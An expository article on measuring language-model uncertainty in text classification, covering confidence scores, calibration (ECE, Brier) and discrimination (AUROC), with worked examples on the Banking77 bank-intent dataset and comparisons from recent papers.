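# Using model uncertainty to find where language models are unreliable at classification

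## How language models classify, and how their reliability is measured

Text classification assigns a piece of text to one category from a fixed list, called the label set. A label set may have two entries, such as spam and not spam, or more than a thousand, as in some medical coding. Large language models, which learn to predict how a text continues, now do a good deal of this work because anyone can describe the categories in plain words and get labels back without training anything. Some of those labels are wrong. One way to look for them is to measure the model's uncertainty, giving each label a number that should be higher when the model is less sure. If the number works as intended, sorting the labels by it puts most of the wrong ones at the uncertain end, where a person can check them.

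The running example is Banking77, a dataset of 13,083 customer messages to a bank, each labeled with one of 77 intents (what the customer wants). Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020) released it in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*. The intents are narrow, and some of them overlap. "Tell me why my topup wouldn't go through?" belongs under *failed top-up*, but a message about a top-up that seemed to succeed before the money disappeared belongs under *reverted top-up*. Single words can also mislead. A message from someone who has found a lost card and asks whether it still works belongs under *link to existing card*, not *card lost*.

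In September 2026, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues ran Jev, a commercial classification model from TypeSafe AI, on 3,076 of these messages (*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, 2026). It labelled 79.7% of them correctly, which leaves about 620 wrong labels. A bank that wants to act on the labels needs to know which ones are wrong and whether the errors cluster in one kind of message, such as those about top-ups. The overall accuracy doesn't show either.

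A common way to use a model's confidence is to set a threshold below which a human takes over. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, describe a bank that passes a message to a human whenever the model is less than 90% confident. This rule is only as good as the link between the model's confidence and its accuracy, and that link may change. Iqbal and colleagues ask what happens if the bank chose its threshold when one message in ten was a complaint, and a service outage then raises the share to four in ten.

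The same need arises wherever nobody reads every item:

- **Data annotation.** Researchers use models to code crash reports or social-science texts, and the labels become data for a later analysis. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, warn that overall accuracy is not enough here, because systematic errors carry through to the results.
- **Content moderation.** A filter has to trade missed harmful posts against blocked harmless ones, and poor confidence values put that trade-off in the wrong place.
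- **Clinical coding.** One medical test set in Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, has 1,154 possible codes, far too many for a reviewer to keep in mind.
- **Models grading other models.** A cheap model can judge the routine cases and pass the hard ones to a stronger judge, provided its confidence really is lower on the hard ones.

### Three ways to make a classifier

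In **zero-shot classification**, the prompt contains instructions, the label set and the text, but no worked examples. For the Banking77 dataset, Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, told the model to act as a customer-support analyst for an online bank and choose, from a list of permitted intents, the most specific one that fits a query such as "How do I locate my card?" The same model can sort forum posts or film reviews if given a different list. They tested eleven open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) on five datasets. The most accurate, Gemma 4 31B, averaged about 80%, compared with 78.8% for Jev.

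Unlike an ordinary language model, Jev writes no text. The caller sends a question with a list of options, and the model returns a probability for each option. Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 early papers on such "typed decision models" and found no accuracy advantage over taking label probabilities from a comparable ordinary model. The two approaches are also similar for measuring uncertainty.

**In-context classification** adds labelled examples to the prompt, such as ten customer messages with their correct intents, followed by the message to classify. The model's parameters don't change. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) describes the prompt as *k* pairs of texts and labels followed by the new text, from which the model produces a probability for each label. The prediction is the label with the highest probability. The user can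 draw the examples at random or pick the ones most similar to the new message.

**Fine-tuning** changes the model's parameters by training it further on labelled examples until it performs one task well. Classic fine-tuned classifiers build on BERT, a language model much smaller than today's. Li and Wagle (2026) note in *LLM-as-Jev* that these classifiers need a dedicated output layer and a fixed label set. If the bank adds a 78th intent, it has to train the classifier again.

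The extra work usually improves accuracy. Casanueva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on Banking77 and reached 83.4% with ten examples per intent, 90.0% with thirty, and 93.7% with the full training set. So a 2020 method with 770 labelled messages beat the zero-shot accuracy that Jev reached six years later. Šuppa and Kopčan compared zero-shot Jev with the original methods on 46 test sets from published papers, and Jev matched or beat the original on 12.

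How many labels it takes to overtake a zero-shot model varies enormously. Iqbal and colleagues found that DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, needed 100 to 250 on hate speech and 2,500 to 5,000 on one intent dataset, and never clearly got ahead on another. (Their tests offered the models between 3 and 22 options at a time, an easier task than choosing among all 77.)

Jev came out behind in zero-shot classification on 34 test sets. For 18 of them, Šuppa and Kopčan attribute the gap mainly to an annotation convention that the label's name doesn't convey. In one hate-speech dataset, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the label literally and gave it to 85 test posts, while the annotators had given it to 150. Such posts may not be ambiguous under the label's literal meaning, so some of these mistakes may be confident errors,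 meaning wrong labels given with high confidence.

### From next-token probabilities to label probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A chatbot picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process, but a classifier can stop after a single step.

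Deußer and colleagues gave every option a one-token code (A, B, C and so on), told two open-weight models to answer with the code only, and read off the probability of each code as the next token. They then dropped all other tokens and rescaled the codes' probabilities to sum to 1.

The example of the customer whose top-up went through and then disappeared can be simplified to three labels, coded A for *reverted top-up*, B for *failed top-up* and C for *pending top-up*. If the model assigns a probability of 0.570 to A, 0.285 to B and 0.095 to C, the remaining 0.050 is spread over tokens that are not label codes. Dividing the three label probabilities by their sum, 0.95, gives a distribution over labels of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The model therefore predicts *reverted top-up* with a confidence of 0.60.

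Rescaling would be dubious if most of the probability fell outside the codes. In tests by Deußer and colleagues, at least 99.7% of the probability fell on valid codes for the typical question, and at least 93% did for 99% of questions. Real label names such as *card_in_transit* often span several tokens, in which case a single prediction step is not enough.

The causes of a model's uncertainty also depend on the task. Cook and Song argue that in question answering, uncertainty depends mainly on whether the model knows the fact. Classifying a message to a bank requires little recall, and the uncertainty comes from how hard it is to fit the text to one of the categories. Much of the research on confidence in language models used question answering, so its findings need testing on classification before anyone relies on them there.

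### Three uncertainty scores

Write p₁ for the highest label probability, p₂ for the second highest, and so on down. The three simplest scores are:

- **One minus the top probability:** 1 − p₁. For the top-up message this is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40.
- **The margin:** p₁ − p₂, here 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. A small margin means that two labels are nearly tied, so the margin runs backwards. To use it as an uncertainty score, take one minus the margin, 0.70.
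- **Entropy:** H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, the sum running over all labels. Here the three terms are 0.306, 0.361 and 0.230, and H = 0.90.

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and is highest, at ln K, when all K labels are equally likely. The maximum is 1.10 with three labels and 4.34 with 77, so raw entropies from label sets of different sizes are not comparable.

The scores can disagree about which of two messages is the more doubtful. Compare the top-up message with a second one that has the same top probability but splits the rest evenly:

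| Label probabilities | 1 − top | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

The two messages are equally uncertain by top probability. The first is more uncertain by margin because its second most likely label has a higher probability, while the second is more uncertain by entropy because its probability is more spread out. With only two labels, all three scores depend only on p₁ and rank any set of messages in the same order.

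*Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes confidence, which describes a particular prediction, from entropy, which describes the input. Entropy is calculated from the whole distribution, so it would be the same whichever label the system returned.

### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Suppose the bank has staff check ten labels, with these (invented) results:

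| Message | Confidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | right |
| 2 | 0.95 | right |
| 3 | 0.92 | right |
| 4 | 0.87 | wrong |
| 5 | 0.83 | right |
| 6 | 0.74 | right |
| 7 | 0.68 | right |
| 8 | 0.68 | wrong |
| 9 | 0.52 | right |
| 10 | 0.44 | wrong |

**Accuracy** is the share of right labels, 7 out of 10, or 0.70. It ignores the middle column.

**Calibration** is agreement between confidence and frequency: of the labels with confidence 0.8, 80% should be right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the predictions into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, take the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each, and average the gaps, weighting each by its share of the items:

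ECE = Σ (items in bin ÷ all items) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

With bins 0.2 wide, the ten predictions fall into three groups:

| Bin | Items | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1.0 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

ECE is then 0.5 × 0.11 + 0.3 × 0.033 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.069. The model is overconfident in the upper two bins and slightly underconfident in the lowest. The formula uses absolute gaps, so overconfidence in some bins does not cancel underconfidence in others.

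The choice of bins can change ECE substantially. Deußer and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, a common choice. Using 15 bins for the same ten predictions puts at most two in each bin and raises ECE from 0.069 to 0.257. A few thousand predictions would make ECE much more stable, but an ECE from a small sample, or from a bin with few items, deserves suspicion. Dhar and colleagues report a smoothed version that avoids hard bin edges.

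Calibration also doesn't always improve with accuracy. When Dhar and colleagues added more labelled examples to the prompt, accuracy typically rose, but ECE fell only slightly on average. On one task, deciding when a model should call a tool, ECE got worse while accuracy stayed stable.

The **Brier score**, which doesn't use bins, is the average squared difference between the model's confidence in each label and the label's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better. Message 1 contributes (1 − 0.98)² = 0.0004 and message 4 contributes (0 − 0.87)² = 0.757. The average over all ten messages is 0.185, and message 4 accounts for about 40% of it because squaring penalizes confident errors heavily. Cook and Song use this top-label version. Dhar and colleagues add up the squared differences over every label in the set, which generally gives larger numbers, so Brier scores from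 different papers may not be comparable.

**Discrimination** is how well a score separates right labels from wrong ones, regardless of its absolute values. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For seven right labels and three wrong ones, AUROC is computed over 21 pairs, each with one right and one wrong label.

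- Against message 4 (wrong, 0.87), three right labels have higher confidence: 3 points.
- Against message 8 (wrong, 0.68), five are higher and message 7 ties: 5.5 points.
- Against message 10 (wrong, 0.44), all seven are higher: 7 points.

The total is 15.5 points out of 21, which gives an AUROC of 0.74. A score unrelated to correctness would get about 0.5, and one that ranked every correct label above every wrong one would get 1.

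AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all ten leaves it at 0.74, while ECE (with the wide bins) rises from 0.069 to 0.32. For comparison, Jev, a real system, averaged an accuracy of 0.788, an ECE of 0.086, a top-label Brier score of 0.134 and an AUROC of 0.801 over Cook and Song's five datasets. That AUROC means that a randomly chosen correct label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one about four times in five.

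For yes-or-no tasks, many papers also use AUROC to measure how well the probability of "yes" separates actual positives from actual negatives, which is different from separating right labels from wrong ones. Deußer and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.982 in this second sense for Jev's detection of prompt injections, texts that try to hijack a model with hidden instructions. Although this ranking was nearly perfect, Jev caught only half of the attacks because the cut-off of 0.5 was too high.

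## What accuracy and calibration leave out

Take three invented classifiers that label the same 1,000 customer messages and each get 800 right. They differ only in the confidence they attach to their labels:

| Classifier | Confidence | Items | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| B | 0.95 | 600 | 570 | 30 |
| B | 0.575 | 400 | 230 | 170 |
| C | 0.99 | 600 | 570 | 30 |
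| C | 0.90 | 400 | 230 | 170 |

Model A gives every label a confidence of 0.8, and 80% of its labels are right, so it is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is 0. But its right and wrong labels get the same confidence, so the confidence is useless for telling them apart, and the AUROC is 0.5.

B is also perfectly calibrated: 95% of its labels are right at confidence 0.95, and 57.5% are right at 0.575. But 170 of its 200 errors are in the less confident group, so its AUROC is 0.78.

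C splits the messages exactly as B does, but with confidences of 0.99 and 0.90. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.04 and 0.325, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.325 = 0.154. C ranks the labels in the same order as B, so AUROC is still 0.78.

Now suppose the bank can pay staff to check 400 labels and correct every error they find. With A, they have no reason to pick one message over another, so they check 400 at random and fix about 80 errors, leaving about 120. With B or C, they check the less confident group and fix 170 errors, leaving 30. Accuracy rises to about 88% with A and 97% with B or C.

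A and B have the same accuracy and the same ECE, so a results table with only those two columns can't show which one to use. C has by far the worst ECE of the three, yet for this job it is exactly as good as B.

The Brier score does separate A (0.160) from B (0.126), because it rewards both confidence that matches accuracy and confidence that differs between right and wrong labels. But it ranks C last, at 0.169, behind A, whose confidence can't be used to find any of its errors. Someone who needs to find wrong labels therefore has to measure discrimination separately.

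### Why calibration can't be the only test

Calibration is the usual way to evaluate a language model's confidence. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) gives two arguments against relying on it alone.

One way to bring any model's calibration error to zero is to replace every confidence with the model's overall accuracy, which is the general form of classifier A. All the predictions then fall into one bin, where mean confidence equals accuracy. This doesn't require reading any of the texts, and it destroys whatever information the original confidences held.

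A change to a model can unintentionally weaken its discrimination while improving its calibration. Matta and colleagues compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a variant that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers people prefer. The variant had a lower calibration error, 0.325 against 0.365, measured with a root-mean-square variant of ECE. But its AUROC was 0.498 against 0.591, so its confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. The comparison used only 200 questions and the original model's discrimination was already weak, so some of that drop may be noise.

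The other argument is that calibration depends on the set of inputs as well as the model. A model can be well calibrated on a whole test set and badly calibrated on parts of it. To prove this, Matta and colleagues take the subset of items the model got wrong. Accuracy on that subset is zero in every confidence bin, so any confidence above zero is calibration error.

That proof relies on the set of wrong answers, which no one can pick out in advance and on which any model that makes mistakes with some confidence would fail. The argument is stronger for groups that a user can pick out, such as topics. Suppose 100 of the 600 messages to which B gives confidence 0.95 are about top-ups, and B labels 80 of those and 490 of the other 500 correctly. That is 570 out of 600, or 95%, so ECE is still zero. But B is overconfident by 15 percentage points on the top-up messages, which account for 20 of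 its 30 confident errors. The bank therefore can't use the overall ECE to find out whether errors cluster in one kind of message.

AUROC can hide this problem too, because it is an average over whatever items are in the test set. It can be high overall and low for one topic.

Calibration and discrimination often improve together. In Matta and colleagues' main experiment, on 1,500 factual questions, the best of three confidence methods sampled 16 answers per question and used the share that agreed as its confidence score. It had both the lowest calibration error (0.251) and the highest AUROC (0.825). Asking the model to state a probability did much worse on both, at 0.778 and 0.559. Good calibration may therefore suggest good discrimination, but a user who needs good discrimination still has to check for it.

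### Accuracy distorts comparisons of calibration

Calibration can also mislead when people use it to compare models. A paper may report that a large model has a lower ECE than a small one and conclude that the large model's confidence is more trustworthy. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the large model can have a lower ECE just because it makes fewer mistakes.

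Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence *q* and gets a share *a* of the answers right. All the answers fall into one bin with mean confidence *q* and accuracy *a*, so

ECE = |*q* − *a*|.

If the model is overconfident, *q* is larger than *a*, and this becomes

ECE = *q* − *a*.

Two models that both report 0.95 confidence for every prediction, with accuracies of 0.70 and 0.85, have ECEs of 0.25 and 0.10. Each extra point of accuracy here lowers the ECE by a point, although the confidence hasn't changed. The Brier score has the same problem. For a model with accuracy *a* that always reports confidence *q*, it equals *q*² + *a*(1 − 2*q*), which gives 0.27 for the less accurate model and 0.14 for the other.

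Constant confidence is an extreme case, but the result also holds in a more general one. Let two models have the same spread of confidence over their right answers, with mean μ₁, and the same spread over their wrong answers, with mean μ₀. If both are overconfident in every bin, ECE is simply mean confidence minus accuracy:

ECE = *a*μ₁ + (1 − *a*)μ₀ − *a* = μ₀ − *a*(1 − μ₁ + μ₀).

Suppose, for example, that two models have the same distribution of confidence on right answers, with mean μ₁ = 0.95, and the same distribution on wrong answers, with mean μ₀ = 0.85. If one model has an accuracy of 0.70 and the other 0.85, their ECEs are 0.22 and 0.085. Their AUROCs are the same, because AUROC depends only on those two distributions.

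Real models differ in more than accuracy, so Yang and colleagues examined how much this matters in practice, using eight pairs of open-weight models. Three pairs were a larger and a smaller model from the same family, and five were the same model with more or less reasoning before the answer. They compared each pair on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks, for a total of 40 comparisons. The more accurate one model was than its partner, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to its partner's (correlation −0.67, 95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.45).

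The correlation alone doesn't settle the matter, since more accurate models might also have better confidence. To separate the two explanations, Yang and colleagues use three comparisons that control for accuracy:

- **Same outcomes.** Keep only the items that both models got right or both got wrong. The two models then have equal accuracy by construction. The median comparison kept 78% of the items, and the lowest kept 55%.
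- **Same mix of outcomes.** Keep every item, but reweight the more accurate model's answers until its weighted accuracy matches the other model's. To bring an accuracy of 0.85 down to 0.70, each right answer counts as 0.70/0.85 = 0.82 of an answer and each wrong one as 0.30/0.15 = 2. The two constant-confidence models above then both have an ECE of 0.25, as they should.
- **Same candidate answers.** Put both models' answers into one pool and have each model rate every answer in it. Neither model then gets the benefit of rating only its own answers.

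When accuracy was controlled for, the model with the better raw score often came out worse, which Yang and colleagues call a ranking reversal. They tested 120 cases, using three ways of getting a confidence from each model. The model with the better raw ECE stayed ahead in all three accuracy-controlled comparisons in only 28.3% of cases. The reversal rate for a given method and comparison ranged from 0% to 53% between large and small models, and reached 65% between reasoning and non-reasoning modes.

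Those rates may partly reflect chance, because a raw winner has to hold up in three separate tests and a small lead can flip. But resampling the data suggests that chance isn't the main explanation. For the median reversal, the raw and controlled results still pointed in opposite directions in about 92% of resamples. Reversals were also much less common when the two models' accuracies were within 0.1 of each other, which fits the idea that accuracy causes them, although the rate didn't keep rising as the gap grew beyond 0.1.

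None of the five benchmarks is a text-classification task. Rankings were most stable on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, where half of the raw winners passed every test. On GPQA Diamond, which is also multiple choice, only 25% did, so a fixed set of options doesn't guarantee stable rankings. One of the three comparisons should be easy to run on classifiers, because models that give a probability to every label have already rated the same candidates.

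A bank choosing a model for its own messages can still use raw ECE, which measures how far the model's confidence is from its accuracy on those messages, whatever the cause. The correction matters for broader claims, such as that larger models or reasoning models are better at estimating their own reliability.

### Eighty models on the same questions

The largest comparison of accuracy, calibration and discrimination comes from Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. They ran 80 models on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions in subjects from law to physics. Each model wrote a short explanation, chose an option and stated its confidence. From each response they took three kinds of uncertainty:

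- a **token-probability score**, based on the average log-probability of the tokens in the whole response;
- a **stated number**, the confidence from 0 to 100 that the model wrote down;
- a **hedging score**, for which a second language model read the response and rated how sure its wording sounded.

The models are old by now, but their results show how loosely the three properties can go together:

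| Model | Uncertainty | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | stated number | 0.175 | 0.782 | 0.513 |
| GPT-4.1 | stated number | 0.791 | 0.176 | 0.748 |
| Grok 3 beta | stated number | 0.774 | 0.081 | 0.790 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | hedging | 0.635 | 0.252 | 0.781 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | hedging | 0.915 | 0.064 | 0.601 |

GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 beta were about equally accurate, but GPT-4.1's ECE was more than twice as high. High accuracy therefore didn't guarantee good calibration.

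In the last two rows, Phi-4-reasoning beat GPT-4.1 nano by 28 points in accuracy and had about a quarter of its ECE, but its hedging was less useful for finding errors. Phi-4-reasoning's hedging separated its right answers from its wrong ones only slightly better than chance, while GPT-4.1 nano's did so fairly well. Without AUROC, a results table would omit this difference, and Phi-4-reasoning would look better in every way. Over all 80 models, Tao and colleagues found a generally low rank correlation between ECE and AUROC, and for the hedging score it was close to zero.

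Accuracy also affects the comparison between Gemma 3 1B and GPT-4.1. If both models were overconfident in every bin, their average stated confidence was accuracy plus ECE, or about 0.96 for Gemma and 0.97 for GPT-4.1. The 0.6 difference between their ECEs would then come almost entirely from GPT-4.1 being right far more often. GPT-4.1's higher AUROC is better evidence than its lower ECE that its confidence was more useful.

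AUROC can mislead as well. Some of the smallest models had surprisingly high AUROCs on the hedging score. Qwen3-0.6B reached 0.763, compared with 0.526 for its stated confidence numbers. Tao and colleagues found that small models often ignored the requested format or left out any hedging. The judging model tended to rate such responses as very uncertain, and many of them were wrong. The score was therefore partly detecting sloppy responses, which may still be useful but is different from detecting doubt that a model expresses. Tao and colleagues also dropped an average of 17% of responses because they couldn't extract an answer or a confidence, so the figures describe only the remaining responses.

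Multiple-choice questions have fixed options, as classification does, but they mostly test knowledge and reasoning. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) provides a second small piece of evidence, from medical diagnosis with a forced choice of answer. It reports that GPT-4.1 mini was more accurate than GPT-4.1 nano but had a lower AUROC (0.786 against 0.873). Each model had only 108 trials, and AUROC depends on how the errors among them rank against the correct answers, so the order of the two models could easily change in a larger test.

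### The price of weak discrimination

Even perfect calibration leaves a user with a hard choice if discrimination is weak. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) illustrate this in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* with a simulation of 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong. They drew confidences for the right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, then recalibrated the confidences to match accuracy almost perfectly, so that poor calibration couldn't explain any remaining problem. The AUROC was 0.71.

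The simulated system withholds every answer whose confidence is below a threshold. Raising the threshold enough to cut wrong answers from 25% to 5% of all questions also discards 52% of the right answers. Out of 100 questions, the system would go from 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones to 36 right, 5 wrong and 59 withheld, so about one in eight of the answers it still gives would be wrong.

Fewer right answers are lost when the uncertainty score is better at separating them from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues estimate a loss of about 28% of right answers at an AUROC of 0.85, falling below 5% only when AUROC reaches 0.95. Published AUROCs for realistic factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

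This is a model of factual question answering, and withholding a right answer has different consequences in classification. A chatbot's user loses the answer, whereas a member of staff can read a message that a classifier left unlabelled and supply the label in a minute or so. The 52% also depends on the distributions that Yona and colleagues chose. Still, Jev's average AUROC of 0.801 on Cook and Song's five classification datasets is in the same range as the question-answering results, so a bank using Jev should expect to send many right labels for review along with the wrong ones.

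With classifier B, for example, withholding the 400 least confident labels cuts errors from 20% to 3% of all messages, but it also sends staff 230 of the 800 correctly labeled messages (29%).

This trade-off can differ between classifiers with the same AUROC. A hypothetical classifier D is also right on 800 of 1,000 messages, and its less confident group contains just 125 messages, 115 of them wrong. Its AUROC is 0.78, the same as B's. If staff have time for 125 checks, they find 115 errors with D and about 53 with B. If they have time for 400, they find about 142 with D and 170 with B. The better classifier therefore depends on how many messages the bank can check. For this reason, Yona and colleagues advise against relying on AUROC, as well as ECE, and recommend plotting the whole curve of errors against right answers kept.

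### When a less accurate model is the better choice

Discrimination matters most when a person can label the messages the model is likely to get wrong. Suppose a staff member labels 80% of messages correctly, whether or not the model is confident. With B, the best policy is to accept the model's label in the confident group, where it is right 95% of the time, and use the staff member's label in the other group, where the model is right only 57.5% of the time. This policy labels 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 89% of messages correctly.

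Suppose the bank switches to a newer model that labels 850 messages correctly instead of 800, but gives every label a confidence of 0.85. Staff cannot tell its correct labels from its incorrect ones. Because the model is more accurate than they are on average, they should accept every label, and the final accuracy is 85%, which is lower than they would get with the older, less accurate model.

Li and Steyvers (2025) call this an inversion in *Beyond Accuracy*. They derive a general formula for the joint accuracy of a person and an AI system, which depends on the person's confidence, the system's accuracy and how much the system's confidence differs between right and wrong predictions. They also ran an experiment in which 110 people judged which colour of dot was most common in a noisy animation and could see an AI prediction with its confidence. People made better decisions when the AI's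 confidence better separated right predictions from wrong ones, and some inversions appeared.

The theory assumes that people know how accurate they are and switch between their own judgment and the model's at the best point, which real staff may not do. The bank example also assumes that staff are equally accurate on every message. Messages that are hard for a model may well be hard for people too, which would shrink B's advantage.

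In the bank example, B comes out ahead only if staff are right more than 70% of the time. Below that, the newer model is the better choice. At the extreme, someone who picks one of the 77 intents at random should always accept the model's label, so only the model's accuracy matters. Li and Steyvers found the same limit in their general model.

### What discrimination can't supply

Accuracy is needed for a more basic reason too, because AUROC doesn't measure how many errors there are. If B's accuracy rose to 98% and the less confident group still held 85% of the errors and 29% of the right labels, AUROC would stay at 0.78. But there would be only 20 errors in 1,000 messages, and staff would have to check about 300 messages to find 17 of them. At 60% accuracy, the same group would hold about 510 messages, some 340 of them wrong. Checking the group is probably not worthwhile at 98% accuracy,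 while the number of errors at 60% suggests that the bank needs a different model.

AUROC is undefined when a model makes no errors, because there are no wrong labels to compare with the right ones. This happened in the medical diagnosis test, where one model got every case right with an average confidence of 0.786. Its ECE is 1 − 0.786 = 0.214, which is worse than C's, even though there were no errors to find.

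Discrimination scores are also hard to compare between tasks of different difficulty. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) therefore reports the M-ratio, a measure from psychology that divides how well confidence separates right from wrong answers by how well the model performs the task. A value of 1 means that confidence reflects all the information available from the task, and lower values mean that some of that information is lost.

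Calibration makes it possible to read a model's confidence as a probability. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, want every benchmark result to come with a calibration score. They found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They regard AUROC as less useful than calibration for deployment because it ignores the confidence values themselves.

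Part of their argument supports discrimination rather than calibration. They ask the reader to imagine two models that are both right 90% of the time, and prefer the one whose confidence is lower when it is wrong. Classifier A shows that calibration doesn't guarantee this, and they acknowledge that a constant confidence can be perfectly calibrated. But their main point holds. An automated system that acts on a confidence of 0.9 needs predictions with that confidence to be right about 90% of the time.

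Researchers studying language models have sometimes made the opposite mistake and neglected calibration. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* that work on semantic uncertainty, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies, has mostly reported AUROC instead.

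A calibrated classifier's confidence scores let us estimate how many labels are wrong before anyone checks them. Adding up one minus the confidence over all 1,000 messages gives 200 expected errors for B, which is correct. The sum is also 200 for A, even though A's scores don't show which labels are wrong. For C the sum is 46, less than a quarter of the true number.

C's problem is easier to fix than A's. Li and Steyvers note that recalibration after training can often repair poor calibration, while better discrimination usually requires changing the model or its training. With enough checked labels, the bank could learn to read C's 0.99 as 0.95 and its 0.90 as 0.575, which would make C equivalent to B. Recalibration can't improve A's discrimination, because A has only one confidence value.

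## Computing an uncertainty score for each label

Reading off the probabilities of one-token codes, as in the top-up example, is only one way to get an uncertainty score. The alternatives open to a user depend mainly on access. Someone who runs an open-weight model can see the probability of every token and the activations inside the network. A commercial service may return only text, or text with the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens. The methods also differ in how many times they run the model for each message:

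| Method | Access needed | Model calls per message |
|---|---|---|
| One-token label codes | Token probabilities | 1 |
| Full label names | Token probabilities at chosen points | 1, plus a short step for each further branching point |
| Stated confidence | Text | 1 |
| P(True) | Probabilities of two tokens | 1 extra |
| Repeated sampling | Text | Often 5 to 10 |
| Reworded messages | Text | 1 per wording, plus the rewording itself |
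| Several models | Text or token probabilities | 1 per model |
| Probe on hidden states | Internal activations and labelled data | 1 |

The extra steps for full label names require less computation than full calls because the model can reuse its stored results for the prompt.

### Labels that span several tokens

*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) reports that label names in Banking77 average about 3.5 tokens with Llama 3.1. Scoring only the first token can give opposite labels the same score, as with "very positive" and "very negative" in a sentiment task. Some researchers rename these labels "great" and "terrible", but no single token captures the difference between *card arrival* and *card delivery estimate*.

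The usual solution is a prefix tree, or trie, in which labels share a path until their tokens differ. Dhar and colleagues illustrate it with four bank labels: *card_arrived*, *card_declined*, *card_in_transit* and *cash_transferred*.

1. Run the prompt and read the probabilities of "card" and "cash" as the next token.
2. Add "card" to the prompt, run one more step, and read the probabilities of "_arrived", "_declined" and "_in".
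3. Stop there. After "card_in" the only permitted token is "_transit", and after "cash" it is "_transferred", so there is nothing left to choose.

There are several ways to combine these probabilities into a score for each label. Let ℓᵢ be the natural logarithm of the probability of a label's *i*-th token, given the prompt and the label's earlier tokens. Cook and Song compare these rules, among others:

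- **Total likelihood:** s = Σ ℓᵢ, which amounts to multiplying the token probabilities.
- **Length normalization:** s = (Σ ℓᵢ) / n, where *n* is the number of tokens in the label. This amounts to taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities.
- **Branching points only:** either of the sums above, but taken only over tokens that had a permitted alternative. For the normalized version, divide by the number of those tokens.
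- **Renormalized branches:** at each branching point, divide each permitted token's probability by the total for all permitted tokens, then multiply along the path.

The last rule gives label probabilities that already sum to 1. For the others, each label's probability is its exp(s) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all labels.

Suppose a model classifies a film review and assigns these (invented) probabilities:

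- "positive": 0.40
- "very": 0.30
  - then "positive": 0.90
  - then "negative": 0.08
- "neutral": 0.15
- "negative": 0.10

The remaining 0.05 at the first step and 0.02 after "very" fall on tokens that fit no label. Under total likelihood, *very positive* gets 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 and loses to *positive* at 0.40. Length normalization takes the square root of 0.27 because the label has two tokens. That gives 0.52, and *very positive* wins. After rescaling, the label probabilities are:

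| Label | Total likelihood | Length-normalized | Renormalized branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| very positive | 0.286 | 0.392 | 0.290 |
| positive | 0.424 | 0.302 | 0.421 |
| neutral | 0.159 | 0.113 | 0.158 |
| negative | 0.106 | 0.076 | 0.105 |
| very negative | 0.025 | 0.117 | 0.026 |

Length normalization also moves *very negative* from last place to third, although the model gave "negative" only an 8% chance after "very". (A milder rule, which Cook and Song borrow from Google's work on machine translation, divides the total by ((5 + n)/6)^0.6. For two tokens that is only 1.10, and *positive* stays ahead by 0.41 to 0.31.)

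Neither rule is always right. Total likelihood is the probability that the model would write exactly that label, but each extra token can only lower it. When Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense sorted Yahoo questions by topic with Llama 3.1 8B, total likelihood chose short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often. Length normalization favoured "Business & Finance", because "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &" and raises the average. Their prompts didn't list the permitted labels, which probably made the problem worse, since a model can easily complete a long label when the list is in its prompt. Cook and Song did list the labels, and the scoring rules they compared barely differed in average accuracy when the model answered in plain text.

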